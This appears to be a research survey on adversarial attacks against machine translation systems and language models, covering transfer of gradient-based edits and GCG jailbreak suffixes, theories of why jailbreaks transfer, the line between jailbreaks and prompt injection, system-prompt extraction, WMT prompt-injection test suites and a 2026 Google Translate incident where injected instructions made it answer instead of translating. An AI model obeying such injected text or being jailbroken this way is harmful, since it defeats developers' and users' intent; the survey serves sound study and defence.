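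The attack uses no gradients. It first translates the English reference back into Chinese to get a paraphrase of the source to work on. A masked language model then ranks the words by importance. For each character, the attack collects lookalikes that share a component with it or have a similar image. It replaces at most one character per word and about 20% of characters overall, and rejects sentences that look too different from the original.

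Xue and colleagues made the edits for Marian's Chinese-to-English model and tested them on LLaMA-13B, GPT-3.5 and two models from Chinese developers, BaiChuan-13B and ERNIE. The comparison includes three gradient-based attacks: HotFlip, Seq2Sick and a later method that tries to force chosen words into the translation. The table shows success rates on news sentences, measured by the same BLEU criterion.

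| Attack | Marian | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3.5 | BaiChuan-13B | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar characters | 38.2% | 38.5% | 28.1% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| HotFlip | 21.3% | 28.9% | 20.5% | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| Seq2Sick | 19.8% | 27.3% | 23.5% | 16.9% | 19.8% |
| Forced words | 23.4% | 30.6% | 23.7% | 19.9% | 21.3% |

Edits made on an NMT system can clearly lower the scores of LLM translators. Similar-character edits were the most effective on every model in this test, but they lost much of their effect on every LLM except LLaMA. Xue and colleagues suggest that models trained on large amounts of Chinese acquire something like human perception of the characters. A simpler possibility is that these models' training text contains many typing errors, so they can infer the intended character from context.

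LLaMA may have done worst because it was the weakest translator. Its BLEU score on the unedited sentences was 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marian scored 0.178, and the other three scored between 0.226 and 0.275.

The results for the gradient-based attacks are more direct evidence about the usual kind of transfer, and they show the same odd pattern as the nearest-word attack on Google. Averaged over the three attacks, the success rate was 21.5% on Marian and 22.6% on GPT-3.5, which was not used in the optimisation. The explanation may again be that most of the edits changed the meaning of the Chinese source, in which case a language model that translated the edited text faithfully would still count as fooled. Xue and colleagues showed 105 people successful edits, apparently 20 from each method. For each gradient-based attack, people said on average that the changes did not affect their understanding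 in only 5 to 7 of the texts, and that about 4 had the same meaning as the original. For the similar-character edits, both figures were about 9.

The study does not include random character swaps, so it cannot show how much the optimisation contributed. All four language models date from 2023 or earlier. Swapping in similar-looking characters is also a special case, because a reader may not notice the change even though the tokenizer receives different input. A typical gradient edit instead exploits how the model responds to tokens that a reader can also tell apart.

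### The untested direction

None of these studies uses gradients to optimise an edit on a language model and then tests that edit on an NMT system. The closest evidence comes from MT-breaker, whose rewrites for Gemini 2.5 also lowered Google Translate's score by about 11 points. But MT-breaker uses no gradients, and Google's service may rely partly on language models.

A direct experiment would be feasible with open models. The surrogate could be a Qwen3 model prompted to translate, and the victims NLLB and Marian. A search like GCG would replace one or two words in each source sentence to make a correct translation less likely. It should edit only the sentence, not the instruction to translate. Otherwise it might find text that makes the language model stop translating, which would have little effect on an NMT system that doesn't take instructions.

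The experimenters would give each victim five versions of every sentence:

- the original
- an edit optimised on the language model
- an edit optimised on a different NMT system
- an edit optimised on the victim itself
- a random edit that matches the optimised ones in size, fluency and closeness in meaning

The random edits would show how much damage any such change causes, and the edits made on the victim would show how much damage is possible. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether transferring an attack to a different model type weakens it more than transfer between two models usually does. Running the experiment in both directions would show whether transfer is symmetric.

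Bilingual raters would have to judge each translation against the edited sentence, without knowing which version they were reading. If random edits caused a serious error in 5% of translations and transferred edits in 12%, about 250 sentences per version would be enough to detect the difference in four out of five such experiments. Even at that size, human rating of five versions for several victim models would be the main expense.

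### Round trips and recordings

A translation system can also undo an attack meant for another model. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) took film reviews that six existing attacks had edited to fool an English sentiment classifier. They translated each review into Spanish, German or French and back, then ran the classifier again. On average, over 66% of the edits stopped working after a round trip through at least one of the three languages. For TextFooler, the attack that translation weakened most, about half of the edits still worked after a round trip through any single language.

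These edits depend on the exact words in the classifier's input, and a translator rarely returns the same words. Many such attacks also stop as soon as the label changes, so the edited text is barely past the decision boundary and any rewording may restore the original label. The reported comparison lacks the natural baseline, which is how often a round trip changes the classifier's label for an unedited review.

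The protection is weak against an attacker who expects it. Bhandari and Chen added the round trip to the attack's search, so that it keeps only edits that still work after translation. The adapted attacks found such edits for 60% to 75% as many texts as the original attacks had succeeded on. Edits chosen to survive round trips through two of the languages also survived the third 67% to 74% of the time, compared with about 51% for ordinary TextFooler edits. Ensemble optimisation is meant to improve transfer in a similar way.

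In speech translation, where the input is continuous, the attack on Seamless described earlier also worked for output languages that were not used in the optimisation. Seamless translates into all of these languages with the same model, so this is transfer between tasks within one model. It is not evidence that the noise would work against a speech translator with different weights.

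## Explanations of why some edits transfer

It is not obvious why two models with different weights would fail on the same string of odd tokens. Researchers have suggested that the models represent text in similar ways, that edits act on the same internal direction in both, that one model is derived from the other, or that a model can represent nonsense much as it represents meaningful text. A more sceptical explanation is that most optimised edits exploit quirks of the surrogate, so they usually fail to transfer. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models that chat or generate text.

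### Shared representations

As a model processes a prompt, it computes an internal vector for each token, called a representation, which depends on the surrounding text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) assume that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in these representations. If so, models that represent the same inputs similarly should share the flaw, and jailbreaks should transfer more often between similar models and when they work strongly on the surrogate.

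To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the vector of the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in two models, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Two models that agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours have 50 pairs in common out of 150 different ones, so $m$ is 0.33.

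A judge model scored ten replies to each jailbreak from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength is its average score on the surrogate, and its success is its highest score on the victim. For example, one reply that scores 0.8 and nine refusals that score 0 would give a strength of 0.08 if they came from the surrogate, but a success of 0.8 if they came from the victim.

The experiment covered 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series and 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it worked on the other. The predictions were good for all the most similar pairs but varied widely in quality among the rest. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose, though it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

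Separation can be good even when transfer is rare. If only ten prompts worked on the victim, but they were the ten strongest on the surrogate, the separation would be perfect. Models from the same series tend to be more similar to each other, so shared training data could explain both the similarity and the shared weaknesses.

Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In each of three pairs of models from different series, they fine-tuned the surrogate on the victim's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and added the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. Prompts that were strong on the surrogate then had higher average success on the victim.

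The result for the fixed set of prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. Neither the prompts nor the victim had changed, so the average could rise only because the surrogate had become better at picking out prompts that already worked on the victim. In a second, more convincing test, Angell and colleagues used GCG to optimise new suffixes on each surrogate before and after the fine-tuning, and the later suffixes transferred better in all three pairs.

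This second test is also the best evidence that the explanation extends from natural-language jailbreaks to gradient-based suffixes, though the size of the effect may differ for suffixes. The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the wording of a request. The paper suggests that natural language uses representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of one model. A GCG suffix looks more like a cipher than like natural language, so results averaged over many jailbreak strategies may overstate how well suffixes transfer.

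At Angell's talk, a listener objected that a model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, yet behave very differently when asked for something harmful. Angell replied that this makes a correlation found with harmless prompts alone a stronger result. Even so, the correlation does not show that representations cause the transfer. Fine-tuning on the victim's answers also teaches the surrogate the victim's wording, which could itself help suffixes transfer. A surrogate fine-tuned on a third model's answers would be a useful control.

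*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks that change a model's internal vectors instead of its input text. These attacks jailbroke the model they were built for but failed on others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that text attacks transfer readily because text enters every model through a shared tokenizer. But tokenizers often differ between model series, and many GCG suffixes do not transfer, so using text is not enough to make an attack transfer.

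### Directions inside the model

Ball and colleagues studied what a suffix does to these internal vectors. They build on earlier work that found that adding a certain vector inside a chat model makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusal. This refusal direction is the average vector for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. If suffixes work by moving a prompt's vector away from this direction, those that move it furthest should work most widely.

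Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the model's vector for a request and $a'$ its vector once the suffix is added. Ball and colleagues measured three quantities:

- refusal connectivity, $a \cdot v$, which is high if the request alone points towards refusal
- suffix push, $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, which is the reduction caused by the suffix
- orthogonal shift, which is the size of the change at right angles to $v$

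With $v = (1, 0)$, $a = (4, 1)$ and $a' = (1, 3)$, the connectivity is 4, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four chat models, then tried every suffix on the other requests to the same model. A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. With the other quantities at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and about 37 on Llama-2-7B. High refusal connectivity made success significantly less likely on three of the models. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

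These results are about universality, because each suffix was tested only on the model that produced it. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models with only one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Suffixes with a larger push again succeeded more often when transferred from Llama to Qwen, but too few worked from Qwen to Llama to show any pattern.

They describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, so transfer was easier from the more aligned model to the less aligned one. Perhaps a suffix that can overcome strong refusal is more than strong enough for a less aligned model. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes, so it may simply be vulnerable to suffixes from any source. Eddoubi and colleagues' comparison gives the first explanation some support, because the resistant Llama 2 produced the best or nearly the best transferred suffixes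 for every other victim model.

Ball and colleagues then tried to use their findings to improve attacks. Adding a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate across 20 requests from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but lowered it to about 1% at two others. A reward for orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65% (29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts). Choosing the best setting after the fact exaggerates both gains. When they reworded requests, versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to break, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. The effects have the expected sign but are small, and none of these experiments tested transfer between models.

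*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides indirect support. A vector extracted from one type of jailbreak weakened other types with quite different wording, which suggests that they share a mechanism within a model.

However, even a strong link between push and success would not explain why tokens chosen on Llama should also produce a push in Qwen. The two models would have to react similarly to the same odd tokens, which shared representations might explain.

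### Common ancestry

Many companies fine-tune a released model instead of training their own. If fine-tuning leaves most of the model's internal structure intact, the fine-tuned versions should have the same weaknesses as the original. An attacker who downloads the original should then find edits that work better on the fine-tuned versions than edits found using an unrelated model.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight parent models. They call these models "pretrained", but all eight are chat models that already had safety training. They fine-tuned each parent on five datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. They counted a transferred suffix as successful only if it worked on both the surrogate and the descendant. Each figure below is an average over five descendants and 100 requests.

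| Parent | GCG on the descendant itself | GCG on the parent | GCG with fewer constraints, on the parent | GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 29.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 34.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 35.8% | 2.8% |
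| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 29.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 42.4% | 21.8% |

Ordinary GCG suffixes optimised on the parent were about a third to a half as successful against the descendant as suffixes optimised on the descendant itself. In a separate comparison, Tan and colleagues found that suffixes from a model's own parent transferred better than suffixes from other parents.

Descent from the same weights seems to matter more for transfer than belonging to the same series. In the last column, suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked on 40.2% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 7B but only 0.6% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 13B, which is in the same series. The larger model is harder to break, but suffixes optimised on its own chat version still worked on 9.4% of requests.

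Ancestry cannot be the whole explanation, because edits also transfer between models that don't share it. On DeepSeek's descendants, the suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna did slightly better than suffixes from DeepSeek itself. The attack that Tan and colleagues designed often had a success rate above 60% on the descendants of a different parent. Ancestry may be just one way for two models to come to have similar representations.

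Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the parent model's internal vectors to predict which jailbreak prompts would also work on a descendant the classifier had not seen. For Llama 2 7B, it was right about 75% of the time. But if only 24.4% of the prompts transferred, as in the table, a classifier that always predicted failure would be right 75.6% of the time.

In the defence proposed by Tan and colleagues, the developer secretly rearranges and rescales the parent's weights before fine-tuning, without changing any of its outputs. After fine-tuning, the success rate of their own attack was 44 to 58 percentage points lower across four parents. The rearrangement cannot stop a text edit by itself, because the model still gives the same output for every input. The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, perhaps because training proceeds differently when it starts from the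 rescaled weights. If so, what a descendant inherits depends on how fine-tuning changes its behaviour as well as on where its weights came from.

### Nonsense near meaningful text

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, proposed that a model processes a nonsense trigger as if it were meaningful text. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A search for tokens that make the model write about some topic might find a string whose vector lies among those of real sentences on that topic. The model would continue as if it had read such a sentence. Another model that arranges meanings similarly might respond to the string in the same way, which would explain transfer.

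They tested the idea on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and a trigger that Wallace and colleagues had optimised to produce offensive text. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each trigger and comparison sentence, then compressed the results from 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. On average, the trigger lay closer to the text it was optimised to produce, and to similar text, than to sentences on other subjects such as climate change.

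Triggers about vaccines and the flat-earth theory gave similar results, except that they also lay close to sentences supporting vaccination or rejecting the flat earth, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote such sentences in response. These triggers seem to have captured the topic but not the opinion.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the triggers contained ordinary words related to their topics. Any string with those words might lie near sentences on the topic, even if a search had not chosen the other words. Word order also mattered more than a trigger's rough location would suggest. When Subhash and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the offensive trigger's four words, only six produced coherent offensive text. They also acknowledge that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture.

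The link to transfer is weaker still. The offensive trigger also worked on OPT-350M, but the distances were measured only in GPT-2. Subhash and colleagues saw transfer among models that use the same tokenization algorithm, a result the next account would also predict.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

GCG chooses edits only by their loss on the surrogate model, so some of the improvement it finds may come from overfitting to accidents of that model. If so, transfer should suffer when the victim has a different tokenizer, begins its replies differently or is evaluated by a different scorer. Optimising for longer could also make transfer worse, as happened in one of Zou and colleagues' runs.

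An edit can fail to transfer because the surrogate and the victim use different tokenizers. Suppose the surrogate's tokenizer splits "sunflowerpot" into "sun", "flower" and "pot", while the victim's splits it into "sunflow", "erp" and "ot". The attacker can send only the text, so the victim processes tokens that the search never tested.

Optimizing for a fixed opening phrase can also limit transfer, because a suffix that makes one model begin with "Sure, here is" may have little effect on a model that opens its answers differently. In Tan and colleagues' table, a less constrained version of GCG transferred better than ordinary GCG for all eight parent models, which fits the idea that an overly narrow goal hurts transfer. Edits can also exploit quirks of the scorer. For example, one rewriter learned to exploit Sentinel by writing long sentences that translation systems handled well.

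Attempts to prevent overfitting have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues cite an attack designed to make prompts less dependent on the surrogate. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, it beat ordinary GCG for only two of the eight parent models and never succeeded on descendants of the three Llama models.

Overfitting can explain why a suffix fails on another model, but not why a suffix from Llama 2 works on DeepSeek at all. Explaining the part of an edit that does transfer requires one of the other accounts. Differences between tokenizers cannot explain every failure, because Llama 2 7B and 13B share a tokenizer and the suffixes still failed on the 13B model's descendants. To measure how much the tokenizer, the opening phrase and the scorer each contribute to the failures, an experiment would have to change one of them at a time and keep everything else fixed.

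### Predictions for translation systems

None of the four studies behind these explanations tested an NMT system, so the predictions below are inferences. An NMT system has no refusal behaviour for a jailbreak suffix to suppress, so an edit optimised to make a chat model translate badly would be more useful to transfer. In the table, "random" means random edits matched in size and fluency.

| Account | Jailbreak suffix | Edit that makes a chat model translate badly |
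|---|---|---|
| Shared representations | May disturb the translation if the models represent the suffix similarly | Transfers best to the NMT systems most similar to the chat model |
| Refusal direction | No worse than random | No prediction |
| Common ancestry | No worse than random | No worse than random, unless the translator descends from the chat model |
| Nearby meaning | Brings the suffix's hidden topic into the translation | Transfers if both models place the edited sentence near the same wrong meaning |
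| Overfitting | No worse than random | Little worse than random |

The translation edit would be a better test than a jailbreak suffix, for which three of the five explanations predict the same result. Experimenters could use Angell and colleagues' neighbour lists to measure the similarity between a chat model and several NMT systems, averaging the encoder's vectors instead of taking the last token's. Transfer that rose with similarity would favour shared representations, while transfer that stayed near the random level for every system would favour overfitting.

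The experimenters could also fine-tune the chat model on an NMT system's translations and repeat the attack. Wallace, Stern and Song roughly doubled transfer to Google by imitating its translations. Shared representations could explain this, but so could copying Google's choice of words. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters could fine-tune a second copy of the chat model on translations from another system whose wording is as close to the victim's as the first system's is. If one copy's representations were more similar to the victim's but both copies' edits transferred equally well, wording would be the better explanation.

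## How these attacks relate to jailbreaks and prompt injection

GCG produced both the jailbreak suffixes of 2023 and the injected instructions in the 2026 agent study. The term "gradient-based" refers to how an attacker finds an input, while "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" refer to what the input achieves and whose intent it defeats. People can also write jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking a model to play a character who ignores its rules. Some gradient-based attacks are neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections, such as an edit that only makes a translation system name the wrong weekday.

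### Whose intent the attack defeats

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. People soon used it for jailbreaks too, and in March 2024 he tried to separate the two in a post from his series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). By his definition, jailbreaking tries to get past safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application built on a model, and it works because the application joins the developer's trusted prompt to text from an untrusted source. He argues that an attack that doesn't rely on this joining isn't prompt injection.

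Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program pastes a user's text directly into a database command, the user can include a command of their own and the database will run it. Willison's usual example for language models is a translation app. The developer writes an instruction to translate the following text into French, and the app adds the user's text after it. When a user asked for the speech of an 18th-century pirate instead, the model wrote like a pirate.

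A jailbreak defeats the intent of the company that trained the model, while a prompt injection defeats the intent of whoever built the application, and sometimes that of its user as well. For example, if a stranger's message tells an email assistant to forward the user's sales figures and the assistant does so, the user is harmed. Willison points out that a filter trained on known jailbreaks could miss this message, because a request to forward sales figures is ordinary when it comes from the right person.

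Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who gets the model to ignore those rules has used prompt injection to jailbreak it. Conversely, Willison expects GCG suffixes to break defences against prompt injection, especially those that use another model to spot attacks.

Not everyone follows his usage. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, reports that two catalogues of security risks, OWASP's LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. That makes sense for a list of attacks that arrive as text, but it obscures the fact that jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in whom they attack.

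### Aims beyond the two labels

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, used GCG for a wider range of aims, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They describe the text that the model processes as

$$c_S \oplus x \oplus c_E \oplus t$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. $x$ is the string of optimised tokens, $c_S$ and $c_E$ are the text before and after it, and $t$ is the output the attacker wants. Choosing a different $t$ changes the aim.

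The simplest test made the model reply with a fixed sequence of numbers. The probability of that reply rose from 0% without the attack to 100% with 256 optimised tokens. This was not a jailbreak, because nobody had trained the model to refuse to write numbers. The table gives examples of attacks with other aims.

| Aim | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Repeated a system prompt it had instructions to keep secret |
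| Misdirection | Promised a customer a refund that a car dealer's instructions ruled out |
| Denial of service | Wrote replies averaging 6,019 tokens, compared with 128 normally |
| Control | Ended its reply immediately, whatever came before |

The first two are prompt injections by Willison's definition, because a user's text overrides the chatbot operator's prompt. The last two fit less well. An operator would object to replies that run to thousands of tokens, but the model has neither disobeyed an explicit rule nor produced anything its developer trained it to refuse.

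Geiping and colleagues also searched for strings that made the model refuse regardless of the topic, the reverse of a jailbreak. The shorter strings contained recognisable words for dangerous subjects, and the researchers treat these strings as a clue to what the developer's safety training covered.

Some of these attacks were universal. The best extraction string scored 90.4% on system prompts that the search had not used. This score is the average overlap between the model's reply and the secret prompt, not the share of prompts that leaked in full.

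### Four inputs to a translator

The definitions are easier to test on a system with one clear job, so the table applies them to four inputs that a translation system might receive.

| Input | Adversarial edit? | Jailbreak? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent sentence that is hard to translate | Only if a search produced it | No | No |
| A gradient-made edit that causes a mistranslation | Yes | No | No |
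| A plain instruction to answer a question instead of translating it | No | No | Yes |
| An optimised string with the same effect as that instruction | Yes | No | Yes, judging by its effect |

"The old man the boats" is a correct English sentence meaning that old people crew the boats. A translator may well take "the old man" for a person and produce nonsense. The sentence is not an attack if someone wrote it in good faith. But if a search changed another sentence into this one because the translator fails on it, the change is an adversarial edit, even though the translator receives the same words. Such an edit may still have a harmless purpose, as when Kalikman and colleagues searched for difficult sentences to use in a benchmark.

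A gradient-made edit that changed 100°F to 102°F led Google's translator to report a mild day. The translator was still translating, and the edit had no refusal to overcome. With an LLM translator, such an edit would meet Willison's test for prompt injection, which is that trusted and untrusted text are joined, because the sentence follows the developer's instruction in the same prompt. But his test gives only a necessary condition. The attack must also depend on the model mistaking data for an instruction. An edit that also works on an NMT system evidently doesn't depend on that mistake, because an NMT system has no written instruction to override.

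If someone gives a translation app a sentence that tells it to name the capital of France instead of translating, and the app replies "Paris", that is prompt injection, though it uses no gradients. It is not a jailbreak, because models are not trained to refuse basic geography questions. If the model had been trained to refuse the question, both labels would apply. Neither would apply if a user asked an ordinary chatbot for a translation and then typed the same words, because users are allowed to change their own instructions.

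Geiping and colleagues give a real example of the optimised string. They imagined a user who asks a chat model to translate a Chinese passage copied from elsewhere. The passage was 256 optimised tokens, all Chinese characters. Anyone who reads Chinese would see that it is gibberish, but a user who needs a translation would not. The model replied with a web link chosen by the attacker.

It is less clear whether the model treats such a string as an instruction, since the search optimizes only for the final output. Geiping and colleagues found that many of their strings contained words for the desired action, or imitated the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Others consisted only of punctuation and symbols. It is reasonable to call all of them prompt injections because they replace the task the user asked for, but the label describes their effect more than what happens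 inside the model. If a similar string made an NMT system output a link, the result would be a targeted mistranslation rather than a prompt injection.

### Questions that the model should translate

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested plain instructions on six model series. They took 817 factual questions in English from TruthfulQA and used mBART50 to translate them into German, French, Romanian and Russian, discarding bad translations. The models received each question twice, once on its own and once after an instruction in the same language to answer the question instead of translating it. The correct response is to translate everything, including the instruction.

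BLEU detected failures poorly. For a question about films banned in Australia, a good translation scored 23 and an answer to the question scored 39, because the answer shared more word sequences with the reference. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark. This method is simple but can misclassify outputs. Some T5 models returned blank space, which counts as a successful attack, and Llama 2 often repeated the English question without translating it, which counts as a correct translation.

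Larger models did not resist the instruction reliably better, and some resisted it less:

- For GPT-3 and InstructGPT translating from English into German and French, accuracy peaked at the second or third of four sizes, then fell sharply at 175 billion parameters. Two later models of the same size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline.
- Llama 2 got worse with size when translating into English without an example in the prompt. A single example translation was enough to prevent the decline.
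- Llama-2-chat got worse and then better.
- T5 and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend.

Larger models may be better at following instructions, including injected ones. But the reversal among models of the same size suggests that training matters too. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Sun and Miceli-Barone also found that models failed more often on questions written in English. The table shows their average accuracy for two languages.

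| Direction | Question alone | With the instruction | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% | 27.5 |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% | 24.5 |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% | 19.2 |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% | 19.4 |

Accuracy is lower for English questions, but most of the difference is present without the attack. The injected instruction lowered accuracy by about the same number of points in both translation directions. The averages also cover different models, because T5 and FLAN-T5 translated only from English.

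### The 2024 test suite

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) ran a broader version on the systems in that year's competition at WMT, the annual machine translation conference. Their tests covered every language pair in the competition, including two that do not start from English, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese.

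The suite has five kinds of attack. The direct attack again tells the system to answer instead of translating. The "task switch" begins with a sentence and its finished translation, then gives a new instruction and a question, so that the developer's instruction seems to have been carried out already. A second version of the task switch adds an example question and answer. The last two attacks repeat both task switches in JSON, a data-exchange format, in case the application uses it internally.

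GPT-4o mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or neither. The table shows the share it classified as answers, averaged over all language pairs.

| System type | No attack | Direct | Task switch | Task switch with example | JSON | JSON with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General LLMs | 6% | 46% | 39% | 36% | 13% | 22% |
| LLMs fine-tuned to translate | 6% | 26% | 31% | 27% | 10% | 10% |
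| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| Other submissions | 6% | 22% | 30% | 23% | 13% | 14% |

Systems built for translation resisted the direct instruction better than general LLMs. The online services answered about one in seven questions, while the general LLMs answered almost half, even though their prompts contained four example translations. With the task switch, the gap was only 7 to 9 percentage points. Specialised training therefore helps, but how much depends on the wording of the attack.

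The "other submissions" are the closest the suite comes to a test of NMT systems. They include encoder-decoder models and systems whose architecture is unknown. Miceli-Barone and Sun note that this group did worse than most others on every task. The low scores seem to have more to do with poor translation than with obedience to the injected instruction, so they may not contradict the idea that dedicated translators are safer. Many of these systems translated badly even without an attack, when the judge accepted only 62% of the group's outputs as translations, compared with over 90% for each of the other types. Under the direct attack, they gave fewer answers than general or fine-tuned LLMs.

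This group's 22% answer rate is still surprising, since an ordinary NMT system never learns to answer questions. Some of the systems with unknown architectures may contain language models. The judge probably made mistakes too, since it labelled 6% or 7% of outputs as answers when there was no attack. The judge is also a language model, and the text it reads may contain the injected instruction, so the attack could have affected its verdicts.

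The suite's summary score for successful attacks has a similar problem. It averages 0.27 on questions with no attack, so only increases above that level are much evidence that an attack worked. Under the direct attack, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 for general LLMs, stayed at 0.29 for the other submissions and fell from 0.26 to 0.20 for the online services.

For the two language pairs whose source is not English, writing the injected instruction in English did not always make the attack more effective. When a direct instruction was in English instead of Czech or Japanese, the share of answers rose by 16 percentage points for fine-tuned LLMs and 17 for online services, but fell by 23 for general LLMs.

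Systems that translated better without an attack also tended to resist attacks better, but their BLEU scores explained only 14% of the variation in resistance. The evidence that purpose-trained translators are more robust comes from the 2024 suite. Miceli-Barone and Sun credit their earlier study with this finding, but that study tested no purpose-trained translators and used mBART50 only to prepare the questions.

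A search found no later WMT test suite on prompt injection, though one may exist. However, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the competition's source texts would come with instructions on how to translate them, which systems are allowed to ignore. A translator that follows these instructions has to distinguish them from any instructions in the source text, which older systems never had to do. The rules for this year's test suites (WMT, 2026) also let the suites' creators specify the prompt, which would make it easier to compare defences on the same model. The conference takes place at the end of October 2026.

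### Google Translate in February 2026

Google switched Google Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. In early February 2026, a Tumblr user found that Google Translate sometimes answered questions instead of translating them. The user entered a question in Chinese and added a line in English asking for an answer in the translation. A tester who repeated this on 7 February got correct answers to a simple sum and a question about the capital of France.

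Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that only the newer "Advanced" mode was affected and that switching to "Classic" mode avoided the problem. It also noted that the behaviour seemed to occur only with certain languages.

Other users could not reproduce it, or could do so only under some conditions:

- One user tried the published examples around 10 February, both with automatic language detection and with a chosen language, and none worked.
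- Another succeeded only with automatic detection.
- A third got an answer in a desktop browser, but got a translation of the instruction when the browser identified itself as a phone.
- Even the tester who reproduced most of the examples got an answer to one of the questions only about half the time.

Google may have been serving different models to different users or devices, or may have changed the system during those days. The failures therefore do not refute the original reports, but they make it impossible to estimate how many users could have triggered the behaviour. Google had not commented publicly when Android Authority published its article on 9 February. The tester said they decided not to file a report because Google excludes prompt injection from its reward programme for AI bugs.

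The Decoder also reports that someone used the same method to get content that a safety-trained model should refuse to provide. That input was both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, because it made the translation service do something other than translate and also bypassed the model's safety training.

Willison's definition is also hard to apply to this case, because nobody outside Google knows whether the service joins a written instruction to the user's text or uses a version of Gemini fine-tuned to translate without one. If there is no written instruction, no trusted text has been joined to untrusted text, so the behaviour would not strictly be prompt injection. The service would still have treated text it was supposed to translate as an instruction, so a definition based on that confusion fits the case either way.

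### A route that needs no gradients

NMT systems learn their task from pairs of sentences. For example, the training data might pair the command "Close the door" with its translation, "Fermez la porte". Apart from a marker for the output language in some multilingual systems, the input doesn't specify the task, which is built into the system's weights. If a sentence asks for an answer instead of a translation, the system treats it as text to translate.

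An LLM translator is trained to follow instructions, and it receives its task as text in the same sequence of tokens as the source sentence. Developers often put delimiters such as quotation marks around the source text, but Willison points out that these are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat them as boundaries. Telling the model to ignore any further instructions is no more reliable, since the attacker can write text to counter that too.

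Whether a model obeys an injected instruction depends more on its training than on its architecture. FLAN-T5 has an encoder and a decoder, like an NMT system, but its training included following instructions, so it could in principle obey an injected one. Fine-tuning a language model on translations makes it less likely to do so. This fits the WMT results, where fine-tuned LLMs gave fewer answers than general LLMs under every attack.

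A plain instruction spares an attacker most of the difficulties of gradient search. It requires no access to weights, no imitation model and no optimisation. It also depends much less on similarity between models, because developers train all their chat models to understand ordinary instructions. The direct attack in the WMT suite was a fixed phrase that nobody had optimised against any of the nine general LLMs. Those models could all understand it, though they did not always follow it.

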